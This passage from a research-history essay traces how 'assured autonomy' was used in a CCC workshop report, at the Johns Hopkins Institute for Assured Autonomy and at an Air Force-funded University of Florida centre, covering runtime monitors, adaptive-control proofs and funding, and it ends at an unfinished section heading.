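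Other speakers discussed systems very different from military vehicles. Julian Goldman, of Massachusetts General Hospital, described a pump that gives a patient a dose of painkiller when someone presses a button. A nurse watches the patient's blood oxygen from a desk, but the sensor often raises a false alarm when the patient grips something, so the nurse learns not to hurry. If a relative presses the button while the patient sleeps, the nurse may arrive too late to prevent a fatal overdose. Goldman suggested a pump that monitors two signals and, when both indicate trouble, stops and calls the nurse.

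Suppose each signal gives a false alarm in 5% of checks and catches 95% of overdoses, and their errors are independent. Requiring both signals would cut false alarms to 0.25% of checks, but would also cut the share of overdoses caught to about 90%. If a restless patient disturbs both sensors at once, false alarms will fall by less. Vanderbilt's monitors involved the same trade-off, but here the result also depends on how a tired nurse responds to alarms, which there was little reason to include in DARPA's assurance cases for vehicles.

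Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, used the example of a bus hiding a pedestrian from a self-driving car to explain why safety can be hard to separate from security and privacy. The car can slow to a crawl, risk a crash, or use video from another vehicle with a better view. Using the video is attractive only if the car can trust it. Raw footage is harder to fake than a short message giving the pedestrian's position, but it also shows the pedestrian's face. Miroslav Pajic of Duke University reported that a group of cars could limit or detect an attack by authenticating only 20% of their messages, which helps with security but does not solve the privacy problem.

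### What the report kept and what it added

The published report, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues' *Assured Autonomy: Path Toward Living With Autonomous Systems We Can Trust* (2020), shared the central idea of DARPA's programme. The organisers wrote that verification at design time would probably not be enough for systems that learn, and that engineers should "provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions" and keep revising the design. This closely resembles DARPA's definition of continual assurance, but Tate and colleagues had called for continuous certification in 2016, so the organisers need not have taken the idea from DARPA.

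They also recommended limiting the influence of hard-to-verify components and checking their outputs, which is the idea behind runtime assurance. They thought engineers might prove properties of a vehicle's control software, but that verification of neural networks for perception would "necessarily be statistical". The taxiing studies mostly support this, because Katz and colleagues' proof covered only generated images.

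The report covered nine subjects: safety and verification, security, certification and regulation, cooperation between people and machines, ethics, privacy, effects on society, education, and governance. Neema had already asked for guarantees in adversarial environments, but the organisers examined security in more depth. They pointed out that an autonomous vehicle relies on layers of ordinary software, including image-processing libraries with known flaws. An attacker who exploits one of these flaws can alter the neural network's input without modifying the network.

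A good argument for the wider scope is that a car's safety can depend on shared video, whose use depends on privacy law, and that an official can't approve the car without deciding how much risk the public should bear. But the wider scope also makes progress much harder to judge. At the first workshop, Humphreys warned against attacking "a problem that's too broad" and proposed working through a single example, such as anaesthesia. DARPA had at least set numerical targets, whereas the report called for benchmarks and testbeds without defining any.

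### The 13 findings

Topcu and colleagues presented their conclusions as 13 findings, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| Premise | No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance |
| Technical problems | Autonomous systems have many kinds of vulnerability; open environments make the technical problems harder; assurance holds only in a given context and needs updating; it requires a major rethink; researchers need ways to measure progress and gaps |
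| People and society | Autonomy should strengthen human abilities; it is both an economic and social opportunity and a challenge; it will affect the public unevenly |
| Organising the work | The problems require several disciplines; researchers, companies, regulators and the public need closer ties; education and training must change; the country needs a research strategy for assurance |

The premise is too strong, because a machine with weak assurance may still do some good, and holding it back can also lead to deaths. The safety panel had made this point, citing estimates of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors, which autonomous systems might reduce. Goldman called those figures "very soft". The report's introduction is more balanced and warns that excessive demands for assurance could stifle innovation.

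The technical finding about context is the most useful to an engineer. An assurance argument should state what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in its assumptions. DARPA's conditional evidence was a way to do this in software. The call for a major rethink, "rather than trying to merely re-purpose the existing practices", fits less well with the rest of the report, because most of the techniques in its verification section, such as model checking and enforcing rules during operation, already existed.

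The report also describes a circular problem in certification. Companies cannot deploy autonomous systems widely without proper assurance, but complete assurance would require evidence from wide deployment, as the RAND mileage calculation illustrates. Topcu and colleagues suggested that regulators could break the circle by taking calculated risks, but did not say how large a risk would be acceptable or who should decide.

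The finding on education is based on a survey with 132 responses, split roughly equally between universities, industry and government. Between 80 and 90% of respondents from industry and government saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30% of them were confident that new employees were prepared for such work. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, while industry and government ranked safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification above it. The survey is some evidence of lasting demand for the relevant skills, but it covered only aerospace, and employers may want those skills without caring what the subject is called.

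### A network of institutes

The report's main recommendation was that research funding agencies coordinate the creation of a "network of institutes on autonomy". The institutes would bring together disciplines that rarely work with one another, strengthen ties between universities, companies and government, and give the public and policymakers an objective source of information. Topcu and colleagues asked NITRD and the Computing Research Association, which had sponsored the workshops, to set up a working group that would decide how to organise the network and then campaign for it.

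Such a network would have been standing infrastructure, and so would have met one of Rip and Voß's tests for a stabilised term. DARPA had made specialists cooperate through temporary contracts. Permanent institutes could have kept them together for longer and trained students in several disciplines at once.

But the proposal left the budget, number of institutes and timetable to the working group, and no agency had promised to pay. Topcu and colleagues also did not explain how their network would relate to the National AI Research Institutes, which NITRD's supplement lists as a joint activity of the NSF and the departments of agriculture and homeland security. Trustworthy AI was already one of those institutes' subjects, so an agency might reasonably have asked why it should build a second set.

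### "No national research program"

The report called for a national strategy on the grounds that there was "no coordinated approach, no organized community response, and no national research program". DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was then in its third year, but the report does not mention it.

The omission can't have been due to ignorance of the programme. Topcu had compiled the notes in which the safety panel named it. Cofer had described the programme at the first workshop and also attended the third, where participants discussed the draft findings.

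The organisers more probably meant a programme covering all nine of their subjects and all the agencies concerned. DARPA's programme was a temporary project of a single military agency and dealt mainly with one of the nine. It did not cover hospitals, for example, and Goldman had told the first workshop that no funding agency took responsibility for the medical side. Federal accounts also support this reading. For fiscal 2020, NITRD recorded $298.8 million for intelligent robotics and autonomous systems and $187.6 million for networked physical systems, but had no separate heading for assurance. DARPA's entry under both headings was zero, so the programme did not appear in either. It may have been counted under DARPA's AI spending, which was not public.

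Some participants evidently thought that DARPA's effort was too small or too narrow to count. In October 2019, when the programme had been running for well over a year, Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory told the defence panel that "we haven't had a big funding program" for the open challenges in verification. Craig Lennon of the Army Research Laboratory agreed that there was no "giant pot of money" for assurance.

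The CCC exists partly to turn research visions into funding. The statement also supported the request for a national strategy, which is more persuasive if nobody seems to have begun the work. This fits Rip and Voß's account of umbrella terms, but there is no direct evidence that anyone left out DARPA for this reason.

The claim about a national programme is defensible if read in the broad sense, but the one about an organised community is harder to accept, because DARPA had teams from universities and companies working on shared vehicles. Johns Hopkins University also already had an Institute for Assured Autonomy, and two of its staff were on the report's list of participants. The organisers could have made a stronger case by naming DARPA's programme and explaining what that programme left out.

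### After the report

Topcu presented the report in 2021 to researchers in the National Robotics Initiative, a federal funding programme led by the NSF. His slides ended with a call for "grassroots advocacy" and the question "Assured autonomy in NRI 4.0?" A place in a future round of an existing programme would have been a much smaller achievement than a new network of institutes. In CPS-VO's archive, the title of the 2023 meeting adds "Foundational Research in Robotics" and does not mention assurance.

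It is unclear whether anyone formed the working group or created the network, or how much agencies and researchers have used the report. The CCC seems to have turned to other subjects fairly soon. As of July 2026, the latest post under the "Assured Autonomy" tag on its blog dated from May 2021, seven months after the report came out. That post announced a recording of a general discussion about AI, and the two before it were interviews about landing spacecraft on Mars. The CCC takes up about eight subjects a year and can be expected to leave most of them to others, so the lack of later posts probably reflects how it works more than the state of the research.

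William Martin of the NSA attended the first workshop. According to ICAA's *Keynotes*, a page of the later conference on assured autonomy, he joined DARPA in April 2021, and he was leading its Assured Autonomy programme by May 2022. He also co-chaired the NITRD group on networked physical systems, one of the two groups that had requested the workshops, though he may have taken that post afterwards. Redfield gave a keynote at the conference, and Missy Cummings of Duke University, one of the organisers, contributed a paper.

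Several participants also had ties to university centres that used the name. Topcu was an investigator at a military-funded centre at the University of Florida, and Warren Dixon of that university attended the first workshop. Cara LaPointe of the Johns Hopkins institute attended all three workshops, and her colleague Anton Dahbura attended the second. Ashley Llorens, another organiser, worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Some of the people who called for institutes on autonomy already worked at one or had close colleagues who did, so the report and the centres are not independent signs of interest in the subject.

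## The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, in Baltimore, is the largest university body to use the name. Its first co-directors were LaPointe and Dahbura, who also took part in the workshops. The institute belongs jointly to the university's engineering school and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Laurel, Maryland, that works largely for the US government. The university itself provided the $30 million in founding money.

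### How it began

The university committed the money in 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. The idea is slightly older, since the institute's public conference grew out of an internal one in 2019. There seems to be no public record of an exact founding date. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*, from October 2020, credits Dahbura and John Forte, a former APL executive, with the vision for the institute.

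In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, the institute's founders, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), treated "assured" as a synonym for "trustworthy" but did not explain why they chose the word. They described an assured system as one that is safe and reliable, resists attack, behaves predictably among people and other machines, and benefits all members of society. DARPA's definition of continual assurance covered safety and correct functioning but not benefit to society.

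LaPointe and colleagues did not mention DARPA's programme, and neither did the October 2020 announcement or that month's advertisement for an executive director. They almost certainly knew about it. LaPointe had attended the 2019 workshop where a panel discussed the programme, and she and Neema were listed as speakers for an APL forum, *The Future of Humans and Machines*, probably planned for 2019 or early 2020. But the phrase was already in wider use, so the university could have picked it up elsewhere. It can't have chosen the name to win one of DARPA's original contracts, because that competition had closed in October 2017.

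### Three pillars and ten projects

The job advertisement *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (Johns Hopkins University, 2020) attributes the institute's three "pillars" to planning led by the heads of the university and its Applied Physics Laboratory. The technology pillar concerns making individual machines behave acceptably. The ecosystem pillar covers how machines interact with networks, people and one another, and the third covers policy and governance.

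The institute then invited proposals from across the university and chose ten two-year projects, which began in early 2020. They shared $6.5 million, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*. The projects averaged $325,000 a year each, about an eighth of the original annual value of HRL's DARPA contract. Every project paired researchers from APL and the engineering school.

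| Project | Pillar | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| VALUES: unmanned vehicles that learn | Technology | Verification |
| RADICS: AI control of city infrastructure | Ecosystem | Runtime assurance |
| Comparing successive versions of autonomy software | Technology | Continual assurance, in part |
| Learning that takes account of risk | Technology | Safer training |
| Recognising objects despite physical attacks | Technology | Robustness |
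| Explaining the behaviour of deep learning | Technology | Explanation |
| Traffic management for drones | Ecosystem | Testing in simulation |
| Robots that respect social norms indoors | Policy and governance | Behaviour around people |
| Policy for autonomous vehicles | Policy and governance | Public policy |
| Fairness and privacy in medical and vehicle AI | Policy and governance | Fairness and privacy |

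Only three of the ten projects fit DARPA's central methods. The projects on risk and on physical attacks also fit under a looser reading, since Neema had asked for safety-aware learning and for guarantees in adversarial environments. The drone project is closer to NASA's use of "assured autonomy".

Comparing software versions can show whether a new version performs worse than the old one, as happened in the taxiing studies, where extra training once cut TaxiNet's score from 82% to 73%. Detecting a drop that large, with the confidence levels in the RAND calculation, would take about 260 simulated runs of each version. Detecting a rise in failures from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would take about 18,500 runs of each version. The project is only partly continual assurance, because it compares versions of the software but does not monitor a machine in use.

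### A guard for traffic lights

*RADICS*, a 2021 paper by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, applies the Simplex idea to traffic lights. They simulated a two-by-two grid of streets with eight roads leading in. A neural network learned to control the lights by trial and error, with a simple timer as the backup.

Two monitors determined whether the network or the timer was in control. The first measured the average speed of all the cars and switched to the timer if it fell below 4 metres per second. The second was meant to switch earlier. Every ten seconds it used the recent rate of arriving cars to simulate the next 100 seconds of traffic, and it switched to the timer if the predicted speed was too low. The network regained control only when at least a minute had passed and both the measured and predicted speeds were above 5 metres per second.

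Wheatman and colleagues trained the network on 500 cars an hour from each road. They then cut seven of the roads to 100 cars an hour for five minutes. Total traffic fell by 70%, which should have made the task easier, but the network did much worse.

| Controller | Normal traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Normal traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
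| Network only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Network with first monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Network with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The figures are average speeds in metres per second. With only the first monitor, control kept passing between the timer and the network, because each time the timer cleared the traffic, the network took over and failed again. The second monitor prevented this by predicting the failure.

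It's possible to work out from the table how much the disruption cost. During the five unfamiliar minutes, the unguarded network was 2.48 metres per second slower than the timer, and it was 0.16 slower for the 20 minutes that followed. A car on the road throughout would have lost

$$2.48\times300+0.16\times1200=936\text{ metres}$$

The network gains 0.62 metres per second in normal traffic, so it would need about 25 minutes to make this up. Even without a guard, it would beat the timer on average if such disruptions came less often than about every 50 minutes. The guard mainly helps by limiting how bad the traffic gets in the meantime.

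Wheatman and colleagues wrote that their design can do at least as well in the worst case as its backup method. Their results support this only in a narrow sense. During the disruption, the guarded network was still 14% slower than the timer, because the monitors intervened only once speeds had dropped or seemed about to. The design protects only a minimum speed, and only if the backup can restore it in time.

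The second monitor was also simpler than designed. It was supposed to estimate the network's confidence from its internal workings, but the version they built only simulated traffic. They tested one disruption, chosen because the network handled it badly, and called the evaluation preliminary.

RADICS is a form of runtime assurance, but it would not suit most of the vehicles in DARPA's programme. Wheatman and colleagues limited RADICS to systems in which no single decision could cause total failure, which they said probably ruled out self-driving cars. Traffic jams build up over minutes, whereas a car can hit a pedestrian within a second. Sookoor, one of the project's two leaders, also co-wrote a two-page follow-up, *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022).

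### Learning with a proof attached

VALUES, short for Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems, came closest to DARPA's aims. Greg Hager, Marin Kobilarov and Aurora Schmidt planned to combine physics-based models, neural networks that continue to learn, and formal proofs of safety. They planned to test the result on unmanned vehicles.

An invented example shows the appeal. Suppose that equations of motion predict a drone's acceleration and a network learns to correct the prediction for wind. If engineers can prove that the corrected figure is never wrong by more than $a$, the error in the drone's predicted position after $t$ seconds is at most

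$$\tfrac12 a t^2$$

With $a$ at 0.5 metres per second squared, the error after two seconds is at most 1 metre, so the drone must stay at least that far from obstacles. If more flying reduces $a$ to 0.1, the margin shrinks to 20 centimetres. The drone improves with experience, and its guarantee holds throughout. The hard part is proving the limit on $a$ for winds not represented in the network's data.

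It is unclear how far VALUES got, because there seems to be no public paper with results under its name. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), which Schmidt wrote with seven others, describes APL's work on the same problem, but that work may have been separate from VALUES. Schmidt and five of those colleagues had also published a way to guarantee a network's performance on a finite set of examples. The guarantee doesn't cover any other inputs, including the many that a vehicle will encounter in the open.

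### Fairness in eye scans

The project on fairness and privacy had little to do with autonomous vehicles in DARPA's sense. One of its leaders, Philippe Burlina of APL, studied software that diagnoses eye disease from images of the retina. In the preprint *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics*, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier trained on data with no images of diseased eyes from black patients. It was right for 60.5% of black patients.

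The researchers then used a generative network to produce artificial images of the missing kind and trained a new classifier with them. Its accuracy was 70.0% for black patients and 77.5% for white patients. It also detected considerably more of the disease in black patients without raising more false alarms. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the margins of error for accuracy in black patients overlap, with a range of 53.5% to 67.3% before and 63.7% to 76.4% after.

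This is relevant to assurance because an overall average would hide a difference between groups, as it would for TaxiNet in bright and dark light. An official therefore needs separate figures to decide where the system is good enough to use. However, Burlina's classifier does not act on its own, and the study involved neither a proof nor a monitor.

The preprint appeared in April 2020, a few months after the institute's projects began, and Johns Hopkins APL had described Burlina's earlier findings on biased retinal diagnosis in February. The institute therefore probably gave new funding and a new label to research that was already under way.

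The vehicle policy project was even further from DARPA's programme. Its researchers planned to combine traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with surveys of public opinion to find policies that residents would accept. All four of its leaders helped write *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 article in the journal *Health Equity*.

### What the university's own money shows

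Johns Hopkins's spending suggests that "assured autonomy" was more than a way to win grants. The university spent $30 million of its own money on it, about half of what DARPA budgeted for its programme over three years. It also paid for surveys in Baltimore, which it probably would not have done only to please a military sponsor.

But researchers inside Johns Hopkins did compete for money under the name. The university funded the work, and the name let it group research on subjects as different as traffic lights and eye scans. It also had an organisational reason to do this, as the job advertisement asked the new director to create ways for the engineering school and APL to work together. Any broad enough subject could have served that purpose.

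The university also hoped that the grants would lead to more funding. It described them as seed funding, and it advertised for someone to build programmes whose success is measured in "stable funding, translation, and real-world impact". The director had to qualify for access to classified information. The $30 million investment was modest compared with APL's annual budget of over $1.9 billion, and it went to a subject that APL's military sponsors care about. The advertisement describes APL as the largest federally funded research centre attached to a university.

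Jim Bellingham, an expert on underwater robots, became executive director in 2021. Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* says he also advised the part of APL that works on defence and national security. It is not publicly known whether the institute helped APL win any defence contracts. The university paid first, most likely because it was interested in the problem and also expected later income, though the evidence doesn't establish its motives.

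The clearest case of the name attracting outside money is a National Science Foundation grant for student scholarships. HigherGov's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)* records that the grant began in May 2022 at $1.5 million, has grown to $3.35 million, and runs until April 2028. It renewed an existing cybersecurity scheme under the title "From Cybersecurity to Assured Autonomy", and its description calls assured autonomy "a new field that merges cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". A proof that an aircraft stays on the runway would hardly count under that definition. Graduates must work in government cybersecurity for as long as they held the scholarship, so the grant trains people for an established profession.

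### The vocabulary of AI safety

In March 2024, Johns Hopkins APL announced that it had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Department of Commerce had set up with more than 200 organisations to develop AI safety standards. The Institute for Assured Autonomy led the university's part in it. The announcement lists general aims, such as better testing, but no specific task for the institute. It calls assured autonomy "a field", whereas two years earlier LaPointe had told Johns Hopkins APL that it was "still a relatively new concept". Both descriptions came from people with an interest in promoting the subject.

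The institute's researchers had used the vocabulary of AI safety long before this new source of support, which suggests that the institute did not adopt the language to suit it. The APL forum at which LaPointe and Neema were due to speak was meant for "AI Safety communities" as well as national security officials, and its speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

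The best evidence is *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an unfinished draft by Wang and Englander from about March 2021, intended to review the whole subject for the institute's leaders, policymakers and engineers. It takes its definition of assurance from the University of York, in England, and uses "AI safety" because that was the common term. It covers topics that were also part of DARPA's programme, such as unfamiliar inputs and formal verification. But it also discusses the alignment problem, which it describes as the nearly impossible task of encoding all human preferences in a very advanced AI, and the possibility that such systems might outsmart their designers.

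Wang and Englander wrote that engineers, ethicists and people worried about catastrophic risks had until recently been only vaguely aware of each other's work. They named three organisations trying to bring these communities together: their own institute, York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and a consortium mapping the subject of AI safety. They did not name DARPA's programme, and evidently saw the institute as part of a wider effort on AI safety, in which assured autonomy was one name among several.

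### The institute in 2026

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy was still active in late 2025. That year it used social media to advertise seminars on decision-making in unfamiliar conditions, AI in hospitals and robots that care for older people. It had also funded a further round of projects, called Challenge Grants. Chien-Ming Huang, who had co-led the original project on robots and social norms, was studying with Ariel Greenberg how machines could act with concern for others. Tinoosh Mohsenin was developing small robots to search collapsed buildings for survivors.

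Bellingham and Dahbura were still speaking publicly for the institute in 2025, but it is less clear who leads it in 2026 or how many people it employs. Most of the researchers named in its projects have posts elsewhere in the university or at APL, so a count of its employees may not be very meaningful.

The name fits this work if "assured" means trustworthy in the founders' broad sense, but less well in DARPA's sense, since a search robot or a seminar on hospital AI may not involve any evidence that a learned component is safe. The two parent bodies also use other headings. Johns Hopkins APL's *Research and Exploratory Development Mission Area*, which lists work from June 2026, has a theme called "Assess and Secure Intelligent Systems". In August 2026, APL's *SURPASS Projects Tackle the ‘Beyond Possible’* announced grants to three teams, each led by one researcher from APL and one from the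 engineering school. The institute's first projects paired researchers similarly, but SURPASS isn't limited to autonomy or assurance.

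## Two military-funded university projects

The Air Force both funded and named the centre at the University of Florida, whereas Johns Hopkins paid for its own institute and chose the name. On 22 May 2018 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research, invited universities to bid for a centre of excellence in "Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments", according to HigherGov's *Center of Excellence* (2018). DARPA had announced its programme nine months earlier and was signing contracts that spring. AFOSR's staff very probably knew about the programme, but there is no evidence that they took the phrase from DARPA, and NASA had been using the phrase for longer.

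In a contested environment, an opponent jams radio links, fakes sensor signals or listens in. Researchers at Purdue and Princeton studied similar threats with Army money, and Purdue also came to call its work assured autonomy. Most of this research was quite different from the monitors, assurance cases and proofs about trained networks that DARPA paid for.

### The Air Force centre

Warren Dixon's team at the University of Florida started work in May 2019 with partners at Duke University, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Santa Cruz. AFRL's *University of Florida set to become home for Air Force research* put the investment at $6 million. According to UT Austin (2019), the first two years were worth $2 million, and extensions could bring the total to $6 million over six years. Ufuk Topcu, who soon afterwards chaired the organisers of the Computing Community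 Consortium report, took on safe learning and the protection of secret information. UT Austin called the centre the first to study assured autonomy in an adversarial environment. That may be true of university centres, but Neema had already asked DARPA's bidders for guarantees in such environments.

The centre's funding eventually exceeded $9 million over six years, according to the University of Florida's *Center Overview*, a set of slides from about early 2025. AFOSR provided half, and the rest came from the parts of the Air Force Research Laboratory that work on munitions, sensors and space vehicles.

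The University of Florida's *AFOSR Center of Excellence in Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes the team's six research topics. The examples below come from the centre's own list of results.

| Topic | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmooth systems | Motion or information that changes suddenly | Following a path with intermittent position data |
| Adaptation, optimality and synthesis | Controllers that learn or that software generates from logical rules | Neural networks that learn in operation |
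| Networks | Keeping a moving group in contact | Meeting at a point without breaking communication links |
| Asynchronous information | Late or unsynchronised messages | Optimisation by computers that never synchronise |
| Attack-resilient design | False sensor data | Stealthy GPS attacks on drones |
| Protecting information | Eavesdropping | Hiding the goals that guide a machine's decisions |

The first topic includes hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. A drone flies smoothly, for example, but its knowledge of its position jumps when a lost GPS signal returns. Suppose that its position error grows at a rate $a$ during a blackout of length $t_b$ and shrinks at a rate $c$ during the following period $t_s$ with a signal. One full cycle multiplies the error by

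$$e^{a t_b-c t_s}$$

If $a$ is 0.2 per second and $c$ is 0.5, a ten-second blackout makes the error 7.4 times larger, and the drone needs more than four seconds of signal to recover. An opponent who allows only three seconds between blackouts can make the error grow without limit, even though the controller works well whenever it has data. Engineers' proofs therefore have to cover the timing of the switches as well as each way of flying.

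False data can be worse than no data because a drone may keep relying on it. A simple guard might reject any GPS reading more than half a metre from the drone's predicted position. An attacker who adds another 10 centimetres to the error each second may never trigger the guard, because the drone updates its prediction from the false readings. After a minute it could be 6 metres off course.

The privacy research deals with the information a drone reveals. A drone can hide its exact position by adding random errors to the coordinates it broadcasts. But if it hovers in one place, anyone who averages 100 of its messages, whether a teammate or an eavesdropper, can reduce the error to a tenth. Differential privacy, one of the methods the centre studied, calculates how much random error is needed to keep such leaks below a chosen limit.

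### A network that learns in flight

Dixon's group also worked on the problem of networks that keep changing during use, whereas the main taxiing proofs were for networks with fixed weights. The group proves something about the rule by which the network learns, rather than about a single trained network, so the proof covers every version of the network that the rule produces.

Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, consider a vehicle that moves according to

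$$\dot x=f(x)+u$$

where $x$ is its state, $u$ is the command, and $f$ covers effects that nobody has modelled, such as drag. The network estimates $f$ so that the controller can cancel it. The aim is to reduce the tracking error $e=x-x_d$, the gap between the vehicle's actual state and the planned one, $x_d$.

The idea is easiest to follow for a network with a single unknown weight $\theta$, so that $f(x)=\theta\,\phi(x)$ with $\phi$ known. The controller uses its current estimate of the weight, $\hat\theta$, and gives the command

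$$u=\dot x_d-\hat\theta\,\phi(x)-k\,e$$

The first term follows the plan, the second cancels the estimated drag, and the third pushes the vehicle back when it strays. The engineer then defines a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be:

$$V=\tfrac12 e^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$$

$V$ is zero only when the vehicle is on its path and the weight is correct. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the network learns. Over time, $V$ changes at the rate

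$$\dot V=-k e^2+(\theta-\hat\theta)\left(\phi\,e-\frac{\dot{\hat\theta}}{\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is a problem because nobody knows whether the estimate is too high or too low. But the engineer decides how the weight changes, and can make the second bracket zero with the rule $\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma\,\phi\,e$. That leaves $\dot V=-ke^2$, so $V$ falls whenever the vehicle is off its path. Patil and colleagues' rule for a deep network has the same form, but replaces $\phi$ with the network's sensitivity to each weight.

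The single-weight case also gives a limit on the error while the network is still learning. $V$ never exceeds its starting value, so a vehicle that starts on its path always has

$$|e|\le\frac{|\theta-\hat\theta(0)|}{\sqrt\gamma}$$

If the first guess at the weight is wrong by 1 and $\gamma$ is 25, the error never exceeds 0.2 in whatever units the path uses. Raising $\gamma$ to 100 halves this limit, but on a real vehicle faster learning also makes the controller react more to sensor noise. The weight may never become correct, because learning stops once the error is gone.

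A deep network is harder to handle because its output is not proportional to its inner weights. Patil and colleagues treated changes in the weights as if they had proportional effects on the output, and accounted for the resulting error. They assumed that some setting of the weights approximates $f$ closely over the relevant range of states, that engineers know an upper limit on the size of those weights, and that the planned path and its rate of change stay within limits. Under these conditions, they proved that the tracking error goes to zero.

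They then ran 10,000 simulations with random starting weights. The best result for their type of network was 64% better than the best for an ordinary one. Comparing best results shows what each design can achieve, but a typical result would be more useful to an engineer who has to pick starting weights before a flight.

Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, extended the method to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and to vehicles subject to random disturbances. The transformer starts without any training and learns from the vehicle's recent states and errors. Engineers must know exactly how commands affect the motion, but not the drag or the pattern of the disturbances. The guarantee is weaker than before, because random gusts keep pushing the vehicle off its path:

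$$P\left(\sup_{s\ge t}V(s)\ge\ell\right)\le\frac{V(0)}{m}+\frac{V(0)}{\ell}e^{-k_1t}+\frac{k_2}{k_1\ell}$$

The left side is the probability that $V$ reaches a limit $\ell$ at any time after $t$. On the right, $m$ marks the edge of the region where the analysis applies, $k_1$ is how quickly the controller reduces $V$, and $k_2$ is how much the disturbances add. The middle term shrinks as the flight goes on, but the last term stays constant, at 10% if $k_2/k_1$ is 1 and $\ell$ is 10.

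This formula, which Akbari and colleagues took from earlier work, seems too strong as written, because the disturbances in their model never stop and have no maximum size. In the simplest case, a controller steadily reduces a single error while random noise disturbs it. This case meets the formula's conditions, yet over an unlimited time the error is certain to exceed any limit. The formula is more plausible as a statement about one moment in the flight. An engineer would then have to add up the risk over the whole mission, as in the taxiing studies, where small risks on each stretch became large ones over a long journey.

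In an encouraging flight test, a four-rotor Freefly Astro drone flew a figure of eight for 240 seconds with a root-mean-square error of about 22 centimetres. This figure is a kind of average, so the largest error was bigger. A single successful flight also does not test a probability bound.

The method suits contested environments because a network can learn how the vehicle moves while position data are available. Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control*, proved limits on both the learned model's errors and the tracking error. When position data drop out, the controller can use the model to predict the motion until the data return.

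These results come close to what the VALUES project at Johns Hopkins had planned, a machine that improves with experience and keeps its guarantee throughout. They also address the worry Tate and colleagues raised in 2016 that a learning system drifts away from the version that was certified. But the proofs only cover following a path, so a path that avoids obstacles has to be chosen separately. The proofs also assume that the vehicle's state is known, at least while sensor data are available. The purpose of the TaxiNet network was to supply that information, and it was the part that nobody could fully verify.

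### What the centre produced

By its own count, the centre had produced about 500 publications and partly supported about 100 doctoral students by early 2025. More than 70 of the publications had co-authors from the Air Force Research Laboratory. More than 60 involved more than one of the centre's lead researchers, so most of the work came from single research groups.

The $9 million comes to an average of about $18,000 per publication, or $90,000 per student, which is well short of the cost of a doctorate in engineering. Many of the publications must have had other support. The 2024 paper by Patil and colleagues, for example, also credits the Office of Naval Research. The centre helped support the research behind the 500 publications, but it's unclear how much of that research would have happened anyway.

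The laboratory had also hoped that the centre would train future staff. Roughly 40 people had completed doctorates, and the University of Florida lists six of them as having gone to the laboratory. Others went to universities and to companies including Ford, Raytheon and Netflix. The centre also had more direct ties with the laboratory, including a 2024 demonstration in which people at Eglin Air Force Base controlled drones at the university.

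Dixon and his colleague Matthew Hale helped to spread the name by giving invited "Assured Autonomy Seminars" at several other universities. But the centre's slides include a long list of recent results, and none of the titles contains the phrase. The researchers used the terms of their own specialities, such as "adaptive control", "hybrid systems" and "differential privacy". An engineer searching for papers on assured autonomy could easily miss most of the centre's work.

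### After six years

AFOSR's list of centres on APAN, a US military collaboration website, gives the centre's term as fiscal 2019 to 2024, but Duke University's *Center of Excellence* lists Duke's share of the grant as running until 31 March 2027. Akbari and colleagues still credited the centre's grant in December 2025. It is unclear whether the later end date reflects new money or only more time to spend the original funds.

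Meanwhile, the Air Force had moved to a new subject. In January 2025 AFRL invited bids for a university centre on "Compositional Optimization, Dynamical Systems and Control", to study how to combine many linked decisions, from assigning aircraft to missions down to moving a rudder. It offered up to $1.15 million a year for three years, with an option for two more. The University of Florida's *Drones and decisions* (2026) announced a $3.5 million centre on this subject in April 2026. This is probably the centre AFRL asked for, since the sum is close to the three-year maximum of $3.45 million.

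James Fairbanks leads the new centre, and Dixon, Hale and Miroslav Pajic of Duke, all from the old team, are members. Some of its work will take place at the same outdoor test site for autonomous vehicles in contested environments. The centre's name, Designing Integrated, Generic and Interoperable Compositional Analyses of Modern Systems, contains neither "assured" nor "autonomy". The researchers and their funder thus continued together without the old name, which had come from one call for proposals and disappeared with the next.

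### The Purdue project

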